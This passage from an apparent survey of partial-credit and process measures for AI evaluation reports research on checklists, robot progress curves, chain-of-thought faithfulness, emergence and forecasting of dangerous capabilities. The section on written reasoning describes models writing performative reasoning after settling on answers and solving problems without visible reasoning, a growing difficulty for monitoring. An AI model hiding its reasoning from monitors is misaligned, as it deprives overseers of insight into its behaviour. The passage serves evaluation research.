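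Qin and colleagues used the checklist to study *skills*, packages of written instructions that an agent can consult. In 879 pairs of runs, the agent failed both with and without the skill. With the skill, the score was higher by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and lower by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. They describe these differences as improvements and regressions associated with the skill. But if all eight items on a typical checklist are decided, one changed verdict moves the score by 0.125. Two runs of the same agent under identical conditions could easily differ by that much. Rises and falls were also almost equally common, as we would expect if many of the changes were due to chance.

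The method worked worst on SWE-bench Verified. The bug descriptions are short, so the checklists had only three or four items each, and the judge abstained on 42.1% of them. Of 74 pairs of a successful and a failed run on the same bug, 58 were tied. In one pair, both runs met all three items, and only the official tests showed that one of the fixes was wrong. Solution distance has an advantage on such tasks because it is measured on the code itself. The checklist did better on Terminal-Bench 2, which has no reference patches. There the successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in two and the same in 27.

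### Progress curves for robots

A robot leaves no patch and often no useful log, so *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses video. A process reward model uses the recording to estimate how much of the task is complete at each moment, from 0 to 1, which gives a *progress curve*. *Maximum progress* is the curve's highest point. The *cumulative regret area* measures how far the robot's progress stayed below its previous best, averaged over the run and divided by maximum progress. This score is similar to Gupta and colleagues' backtracking term.

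For failed runs, Liu and colleagues define a score called *failure near-success*:

FNS = 0.5 × maximum progress + 0.3 × (1 if it reached 75%) + 0.2 × (1 if it reached 50%)

The thresholds make the score jump. A robot that gets 74% of the way scores 0.37 + 0.20 = 0.57, and one that gets 76% of the way scores 0.38 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.88. A tiny error in the estimated progress could give a middling failure the score of a near miss.

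These scores were applied to recordings from RoboDojo, a benchmark with real and simulated robots. On real robots, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 17.1% of runs but got at least three quarters of the way in 38.8%, so at least a fifth of its runs failed after getting that far. X-VLA succeeded about half as often as InternVLA-A1 (2.4% against 4.7%), but its typical failure came closer to success (a near-success score of 18.2 out of 100, against 14.8).

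A better model can have a lower near-success score. If a model learns to finish the tasks it used to almost finish, those runs no longer count as failures, and the average closeness of the remaining failures can fall. On simulated robots, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had a higher success rate and higher maximum progress than π0.5, but a slightly lower near-success score.

All of these scores depend on the model that evaluates the video. Liu and colleagues counted a run as successful if its estimated progress reached 1, and the resulting success rates differed from the official ones by about 1.5 percentage points on average. This supports treating a score of 1 as success, but it doesn't test whether a run scored 0.6 is closer to success than one scored 0.5.

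Another test used 2,244 stretches of video, labelled by people, to check whether such models can distinguish forward from backward movement. The default model recognised 92% of forward movement but only 50% of backward movement, such as dropping an object, so its estimates of regret are likely to be too low. In cases where the direction depended on what the robot had done earlier, the default model recognised 41% of backward movement. RoboMeter, which processes the whole sequence instead of comparing two images, recognised 90%.

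## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Solution distance compares an agent's code with a working fix, so the agent's explanation of its work doesn't affect the result. Measures computed on a chain of thought depend on text that may not describe how the model got its answer.

A chain is *correct* if its statements are true and follow from one another, and *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain can have either property without the other. If a model used £14 as the price of the pens, chain B is faithful but incorrect. If a model had memorised the answer to the shop problem and wrote out the six reference steps without using them to reach it, its chain would be correct but unfaithful.

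Nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that this would require interpreting a model's internal computation as a reasoning process, which researchers can't fully do. Most studies instead change the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Wrong answers that don't match their chains

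Suppose a model writes all six reference steps, reaches 12.20, and then answers £13.20. Its steps are at distance zero from the reference, but its answer is wrong. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found errors like this in logic problems. They defined logical operators with truth tables, gave some operators invented names, and asked models to evaluate expressions that apply an operator up to ten times.

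With seven applications, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every step was right and the last one came to "true", but the model answered "false". In expressions that mixed several operators, 17 of its 19 errors were of the same kind. When asked in a new conversation what value the last step had produced, Claude answered correctly all 31 times.

These errors look like the nearest misses possible. In a separate run, telling the model to look up every step explicitly in the truth table reduced its errors from 34 in 300 problems to none. Rao and colleagues consider the reasoning faithful and attribute the errors to the final output. But all the errors went in the same direction, so something other than the last written step must have influenced the answer, and in that sense the written reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached it.

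*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) describes a looser version of this failure in Japanese riddles, where a model mentions the right answer, keeps searching and ends with a wrong one. The paper counts any wrong response whose reasoning contains the right answer word for word. That would include a model that listed ten candidates without being able to tell which was right, even though it would be much further from success than Claude was.

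The opposite problem is a faulty chain that had little effect on the wrong answer. Suppose a model overlooks the discount, immediately settles on £8, and then writes steps to fit that answer, including an error in the price of the pens. A grader would find the error, but correcting it wouldn't change the answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for steps where the written reasoning didn't match an internal signal of the answer the model was heading for. Of about 168,000 such steps, 58% were plausible-looking text written after the model had settled on an answer. The share ranged from 37% to 75% across models. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. A first error in one of these steps would therefore do little to explain a wrong answer.

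### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

The standard tests of faithfulness come from a 2023 study by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its chains of thought after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. They then counted how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain, so their test works equally well when the final answer is wrong. Estimates of success potential also cut chains, but they count correct answers.

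The chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets that were easiest for the model without a chain, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. This test ranked the eight sets in almost the same order. Larger models generally depended less on what they had written.

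Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, and concluded that the model wasn't using the extra text for helpful hidden computation. That no longer holds for newer models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer at once, and 51% when the prompt first counted from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the text didn't show whatever computation they made possible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models are becoming harder to oversee. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without visible reasoning even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about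 6 minutes for earlier models.

Tests that corrupt a chain can also be misleading, because many chains end by stating the answer and a model may copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions from GSM8K, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When Garcia put a wrong answer after correct reasoning, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30% of cases, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. The example chains that Lanham and colleagues print also end by naming an option, so their truncation results may partly reflect the loss of that statement.

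*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, March 2026) tested 13 models on GSM8K. Each model received the beginning of a worked solution, either intact or altered in one of five ways, and had to finish it. The study used 100 problems for each kind of change.

| Change to the partial solution | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, altered | Largest drop for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 points (Ministral 3B) |
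| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 points (Ministral 3B) |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 points (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 points (Ministral 3B) |

Wrong arithmetic hurt small models most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% with intact solutions and 99% with wrong arithmetic, while GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92%. The effect of changing units may be overstated, because many questions didn't specify the units for the answer.

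A model that gets the right answer despite a planted error may still have used the text. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, clearly used it when it called one planted value a typo and recalculated it. GPT-4o mini, given 42 + 14 = 54, continued from 54 and got the problem wrong. The partial solutions also came from the dataset, so the study tests how models handle someone else's work, not whether their own reasoning is faithful.

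Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used reasoning chains that Gemma-2-9B had written itself and that had reached the right answer. They put an error in one step and let the model continue. The table shows how often it followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy before the change | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
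| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The kinds of errors differed between datasets, so Jia and Mu also compared numerical errors alone. The model followed numerical errors 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the harder multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Two people independently read 500 of the continuations and agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error.

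This is encouraging for process measures, because models mostly fail on problems that are hard for them, and the written steps seem to matter more on those problems. But every chain in the experiment had originally reached the right answer, so the results don't show how often a model's own mistakes cause wrong answers.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

With ordinary language, it can be hard to decide whether a step is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their reasoning traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

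f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number of steps from there to the goal. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes exploring, so a program can check every line.

One model learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces, and another learned from the same mazes, each paired with a different maze's trace. Both learned to write a trace before giving a path. A third model learned from the paths alone.

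| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths with correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths with traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a trace helped greatly, but it made little difference whether the trace was related to the maze. The gap was larger on a second type of maze. Models trained on that type solved 56.2% of the mazes after learning from correct traces and 89.1% after learning from swapped ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate of the model trained on correct traces to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Position* (2025) describes this as unsurprising because such training usually rewards only the final answer.

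A score comparing the swapped model's traces with correct ones couldn't identify near misses, because the traces are invalid even when the path is right. The model learned to write irrelevant traces because its training data contained no other kind, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary language models write them. Valmeekam and colleagues did get broadly similar results when they further trained an existing model, Qwen3 8B, on the three kinds of data.

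### Scoring coverage, legibility and dependence

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two scores for how much of the necessary reasoning a person can see. *Legibility* measures whether the person who asked the question can read and follow the model's chain of thought. *Coverage* measures whether the chain contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's final answer. A judge model scores both from 0 to 4. A chain gets 1 for coverage if it has only a few of the relevant steps and 4 if it has everything needed, and detours don't lower the score.

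They applied the scores to five reasoning models on difficult questions. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. When they removed steps or scrambled the text, the corresponding score fell, so the judge could detect at least those faults.

Emmons and colleagues scored only chains that ended in right answers, because a confused chain on a problem the model can't solve would reflect the model's ability as well as how openly it shows its reasoning. An evaluator could adapt coverage to wrong answers by asking whether a reader could follow the chain to the answer the model gave. Chain B would score well, since anyone who accepts 4 × 3 = 14 can follow it to £10.40, but the chain that reaches 12.20 and then answers £13.20 would score badly. Even full coverage wouldn't prove that a chain was faithful, because a model could guess an answer and then write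 a complete argument for it.

A measure published in November 2026 looks at how the model uses its earlier steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, calculate it roughly as follows:

1. A language model turns the chain into a graph that links each step to the smallest set of earlier steps needed to justify it.
2. The evaluator obtains the original model's probabilities for each step given only the question, given the question and the supporting steps, and given everything written so far.
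3. D₂ is the dependence that the supporting steps account for, and D₁ is the further dependence on the rest of the text. Both are added up over the whole chain.

The unfaithfulness score is then

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In the shop problem, if nearly all of the earlier text's influence on the total comes from the prices of the pens and notebooks, the score for that step is close to 0.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, said that an expert thought it was correct, and told the model not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the answer step rose, as it should, from 3.1% to 5.0% on the MATH dataset and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder mathematics set. On MATH, however, about 95% of the measured dependence still counted as faithful, even though the prompt had supplied the answer. One reason may be that the score divides up only the influence of earlier steps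 and leaves out what the model takes directly from the prompt.

The score had no consistent relationship with whether answers were right, so it can't rank wrong answers by closeness. It might help decide whether to trust another closeness score, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this use. The score also depends on another model drawing the graph correctly.

### When scoring the text is still useful

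Faithfulness matters less when a person will use the argument itself. If a proof lacks only a short argument about multiples of 3, a mathematician can add it, however the model came up with the rest. Part marks for such a proof are useful even if the model wrote the text after it had reached its answer. They are weaker evidence about what the model will do next, since fixing a step that didn't influence its answer may not help it on another attempt.

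A text score is also more informative about the model when the model can't do the task without writing down the steps. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult questions for this reason. An evaluator can check whether a task requires written steps by comparing the model's results when it answers immediately with its results when it writes a chain of thought first.

This check isn't enough, because the models in the maze experiments needed to write a trace but could use one from the wrong maze. The evaluator also has to change what the chain says and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as Jia and Mu did. This problem affects success potential less than the other text measures, because success potential depends on how the model continues from the text.

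## Can closeness to a solution predict later success?

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, so it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the success rate rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%, and an evaluator who runs ten attempts at each value of p will usually see no successes at all. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate rises from 2.8% to 35%. The average number of correct steps increases by two in both cases, so an evaluator who counts correct steps can see improvement well before the model starts to succeed.

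The average share of steps a model gets right doesn't determine how often it solves the whole problem. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of ten steps right and its errors are independent, it solves 2.8% of problems. Another model might solve 70% of problems perfectly and get every step wrong on the rest. It also averages seven correct steps out of ten, but its success rate is 70%. Forecasters who want to predict success from partial progress therefore have to learn from data how the two are related.

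### Sudden jumps and smooth curves

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it, large models have it, and the small models' results could not be used to predict it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Early language models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right.

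Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A model writes its answer in *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If it gets each token right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability about pᴸ. As p rises, pᴸ can rise very suddenly, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls steadily.

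They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped between the smaller models and the largest. When they scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of token edits needed to correct an answer, the scores improved smoothly.

Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

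Schaeffer and colleagues drew the smooth curves after all four models existed, so the curves were not forecasts. The experiment also didn't test a measure of reasoning, because token edit distance compares only the final answers.

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one edit away from the correct sum, 9724, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also object that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gradual. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported three text-generation tasks on which the jump remained under every available score, including those that give partial credit.

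*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the *Brier score*, another smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used. For a multiple-choice question, this score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose there are four options and each is right equally often. A model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% averages half that, 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

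A more recent experiment may explain why both sides found evidence. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on tasks such as counting, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share that succeeded grew smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could easily see a jump. In a related test on language models, the split also appeared under a smooth score.

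Partial credit can also stop improving too early. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) examines a task where models unscramble words. The share of exactly right answers jumped as models grew, but token edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. The two scores were only weakly related, so a forecast of one would have predicted the other poorly.

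### One research task over three years

In 2026, a researcher asked twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing an AI safety experiment from 2018. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One defends the true answer and the other defends a lie, and they take turns revealing pixels. A third program, trained to recognise digits from only six pixels, then picks the winner. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each model met in three attempts.

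The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded, so counting only full successes makes the ability seem to appear all at once. By GPT-4.1 and o3, the programs looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two debaters cooperate.

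The ten-step calculation predicts this pattern, which here appears in reasoning and code instead of digits. But the researcher tested only one task and chose it when the newest models could already do it. Other tasks may show the same early gains and then stall. The researcher also wrote the requirements. The experiment had been public for years, so later models may have seen more material about it in training.

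Nobody used the early counts to predict when a model would succeed, either. A missing minus sign leaves a program one requirement short, but the count doesn't show how long it will take models to stop making that kind of mistake. The first models' attempts were so far from a working program that there was hardly anything to grade. Partial credit can therefore stay at zero for a while at first, just as the success rate does.

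### How near is a failing agent to a dangerous ability?

Forecasting matters most for abilities that a developer would want to know about before any model has them. In a 2024 protocol for testing such abilities, the evaluation group METR (formerly ARC Evals) asked for a continuous and evenly spaced measure, so that developers could extrapolate it and use it to specify a safety buffer.

ARC Evals' own measure relies on easier tasks. The group sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the last, and adds up an agent's success rates across the levels. An agent that fails every week-long task can still show progress on hour-long ones. ARC Evals acknowledged it had not yet verified that this measure rises smoothly with computing power or matches how dangerous a model is.

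Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to estimate very low success rates on the dangerous task itself. Their *milestone method* divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. The agent starts each one from a prepared state in which the earlier ones are complete. If P(i) is its success rate at milestone i from that state, the estimate for a task with n milestones is

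P(task) = P(1) × P(2) × … × P(n)

This method multiplies an agent's chances of passing each milestone, while the progress rate counts the milestones the agent has reached. The method is closer to success potential, except that the agent usually continues from someone else's work.

Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones 5% of the time. It completes the task in 1 run out of 400, so 100 full runs will produce no success 78% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs 100 attempts at each milestone, the agent will pass each one about five times, and the variance of the estimated success rate for the full task will be roughly a tenth as large.

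If the agent never gets past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turn to *expert best-of-N*, which measures how much help it needs:

1. At each point, the agent writes N possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model.
2. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that would make progress.
3. If that action is number i on the list, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

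The main objection to expert best-of-N in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) is that even a perfect step halves the estimated success rate. An agent whose first idea is always right will complete a ten-step task every time, but the method estimates its success rate at 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that involved running commands, writing Python and solving logic and maths problems. The agents used GPT-4o or, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old models. Each agent made 100 full runs and 100 attempts at every milestone, so the researchers could compare the estimates with success rates high enough to measure directly.

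The milestone method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right result for every milestone in the right order. The measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven, and the method consistently underestimated it.

The estimates were too low because agents found routes that the milestones didn't cover. In one maths problem, for instance, the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks in which each part depends on the one before, so the bias is probably worse for tasks such as fixing several bugs, which an agent can do in any order. As with a single reference solution, valid alternatives get no credit, which here makes a dangerous agent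 look safer than it is.

The prepared states can also introduce errors. On the task where the method failed even under strict grading, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions made the next milestone harder. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, although the agent completed the task in only 1% of full runs.

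Expert best-of-N did worse. It underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates correlated weakly with the measured rates, so they didn't reliably rank the tasks by how close the agent was to completing them.

### What a failed attempt erases

An accurate estimate for one run still leaves out how often the agent can try. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk over many attempts depends heavily on what a failure costs. Suppose there are k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p, and it can make B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The chance that it completes the task is approximately

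- B × pᵏ if every failure sends it back to the beginning, and
- (B × p)ᵏ / k! if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

With four milestones, a success rate of 0.001 at each and 100 attempts, the first formula gives a probability of finishing of 10⁻¹⁰ and the second about 4 × 10⁻⁶. An agent that loses all its progress when it fails needs four successes in a row, and such a streak can start at 97 places in the series. An agent that keeps its progress can have its four successes anywhere in the series, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. The second agent is therefore about 40,000 times more likely to finish, although the two are equally good at every milestone.

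Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, in which two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. They asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer for the same record of 40 failures is only 10.

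These figures assume that no milestone can be skipped and that there is no other route to the goal. Both assumptions caused trouble in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. The figures also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it is from the prepared state. Suppose the agent finds an approach that works for every milestone in one series of attempts out of a thousand, and fails throughout the others. The success rate in tests of single milestones would be 0.001 at each, but the chance of completing all four would also be 0.001, not 10⁻¹². Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that testing milestones separately can't rule this out.

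### Forecasts checked against actual results

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that a model's specific abilities were hard to predict from its scale, while its average error in predicting text was easy to predict. Since then, several groups have tested whether measures of partial ability can predict those specific abilities better. They fitted a measure on weaker models or early stages of training, then compared its predictions with stronger models' results.

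Wu and Lo measured closeness on multiple-choice tests by the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Below the size at which accuracy jumped, the average score hardly changed because two trends cancelled out. As models grew, they got better and then worse at easy questions, and worse and then better at hard ones. One hard question was about the direction in which heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave a probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". So a model may seem to move away from the right answer before it learns to find it.

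Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the jumps on three datasets better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. The test was lenient, though, because they located each jump by eye before deciding which models to use, and chose the curves to suit the patterns they had seen. More flexible curves did not forecast well.

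Another approach uses the probability that a model gives to a whole reference solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried this on GSM8K and on the competition problems in MATH, with Pythia, a family of older models that has eight sizes. Their formula is

−log(pass rate) = a + b × (−log q)ᶜ

where q is the average probability of the reference solutions, and the pass rate is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. They fitted a, b and c on cheaper models and predicted the pass rate of the largest.

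The three constants were stable even when the smaller models had used about 100,000 times less computing power than the largest one. A formula based on computing power alone needed models within a factor of about 100 of the largest. But the three-constant formula's predictions were only about as accurate as those of the alternatives, and slightly less accurate when the model had many attempts. It also requires the model's q, so forecasting the success of a model that doesn't exist yet would mean forecasting its q first.

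The strongest results come from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The method feeds a model an expert's solution one token at a time and records how well the model predicts each token, for example whether the expert's token is among its five most probable predictions. The model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The idea is that a model that can't yet find the crucial step may still assign it a high probability after reading the steps before it.

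A weighted combination of 80 such statistics was used to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for the models' average error on ordinary web text. The weights were learned from other tests, so the ranking is a prediction about unseen tests. However, learning the weights required accuracy results for some of the models on those other tests, and the best single statistic reached a correlation of only 0.54.

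Patel and colleagues also used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on the model's error on web text and 5.5 for one based on the amount of training. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On one of the others it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on the amount of training was almost exact.

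In a third experiment, Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. They ranked more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly. To do as well using the small models' accuracy, they would have needed roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. As in the forecasting argument, the small models were too weak to succeed but already differed in how close they came. However, the researchers used simple multiple-choice tests, and they haven't tried the method on agents or used it to forecast later accuracy on hard reasoning problems.

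A measure can also forecast well in one setting and give false alarms in another. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with the same design and tracked a component in each that attends to the previous token. Models need this component before they can continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The time it formed predicted when each model would gain this ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and it typically formed about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared.

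Howe then used an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not acquire the full ability. The component formed in all ten, so the forecast was wrong every time. A stricter rule that combined the component with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. An agent's improvement at an early milestone, such as setting up a server, could mislead an evaluator in the same way, because that skill is useful for many ordinary jobs.

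The measures that have predicted success are mostly based on the probabilities a model gives to correct answers or solutions, and forecasters first had to fit them to known results. Token edit distance and the count of 14 requirements have only been shown to change more smoothly than the success rate on some tasks. The milestone method can estimate an agent's current success rate when there is only one route to the goal, but it hasn't been shown to predict how a later model will perform. None of the successful forecasts scored a model's own failed attempts, so they don't show whether a late first error, a high part mark or a small solution distance means that success is near.

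## What does a process measure add once the outcome and the cost are known?

After a run finishes, an evaluator knows whether it passed and how much it cost. Paying a judge model to read the run is worthwhile only if adding the judge's score improves predictions based on those two facts. That improvement is the score's *incremental value*.

A score can track quality closely and still add nothing to what an evaluator already knows. If a judge gives 5 to every patch that passes the tests and 1 to every patch that fails, its marks are as good a guide to quality as the tests are, but an evaluator who has the test results learns nothing from the marks. Similarly, many promising medical markers are strongly associated with heart disease but hardly improve predictions that already use the known risk factors (Cook, 2018, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*).

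The usual measure is *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good case ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two good runs score 8 and 5, and three bad runs score 6, 3 and 2. The good run scores higher in five of the six good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. To measure incremental value, an evaluator makes one set of predictions from the known facts and another from those facts plus the score, then compares their AUCs on new cases. Cook warns that AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can miss changes in predicted risk that would alter a decision.

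### A check that neither the agent nor the judge saw

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents that write software tests. Each agent received a Python program with a bug and a description of the bug, and had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once the bug was fixed. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks from seven code repositories.

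The visible outcome was whether the test ran and failed on the buggy program, which a developer could check before any fix existed. The hidden check required the test to pass with the real fix in place, pass again when rerun, and still fail after an unrelated change to the program. In 722 trajectories the agent submitted a test that ran and failed on the buggy program, but only 208 of those tests passed the hidden check. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

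A judge model read each trajectory without seeing the fix or the official results and rated five qualities from 1 to 5. The process score was the average of these ratings. The baseline combined the visible outcome with the cost, measured by the amount of text read and written, the time taken and the number of turns. Predictions for each repository came from a model fitted only on the other repositories.

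The visible outcome alone had an AUC of 0.668, and adding the cost raised it to 0.826. The table shows how much each judge's score added to that.

| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Added to outcome and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
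| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Yan and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the tasks many times and refitting the predictions each time. Only the interval for the largest judge, the 32B model, excludes zero. Adding its score raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876, so about five more pairs in every hundred were put in the right order. The smaller judges may have added a little that the study missed, since it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.024 or more. A direct comparison on the same trajectories is better evidence that the judges differ, and the 32B judge beat each of the others by 0.027 to 0.036 in that comparison.

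Letting the 14B judge reason before it scored improved its AUC but not its incremental value. A second model family showed a similar pattern. Gemma-3-27B added 0.049, while the 4B and 12B versions added almost nothing.

Yan and colleagues then gave the baseline eight simple counts and facts about each run, such as how many files the agent read, how many searches it made and whether it ever ran its own test. The 32B judge now added only 0.020, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.048. They conclude that counting can recover most of what the judge adds, and recommend that evaluators log these counts.

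Their figures don't support that conclusion well. If the counts contained most of the judge's information, they should have improved the baseline nearly as much as the judge did, but they raised its AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. The judge's increment shrank because adding the counts to the baseline and judge lowered the AUC from 0.876 to 0.847. The counts may reflect habits that differ between repositories, which would have misled predictions about a new one. On these numbers, an evaluator choosing between the two measures would do better with the judge.

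### What the judge was responding to

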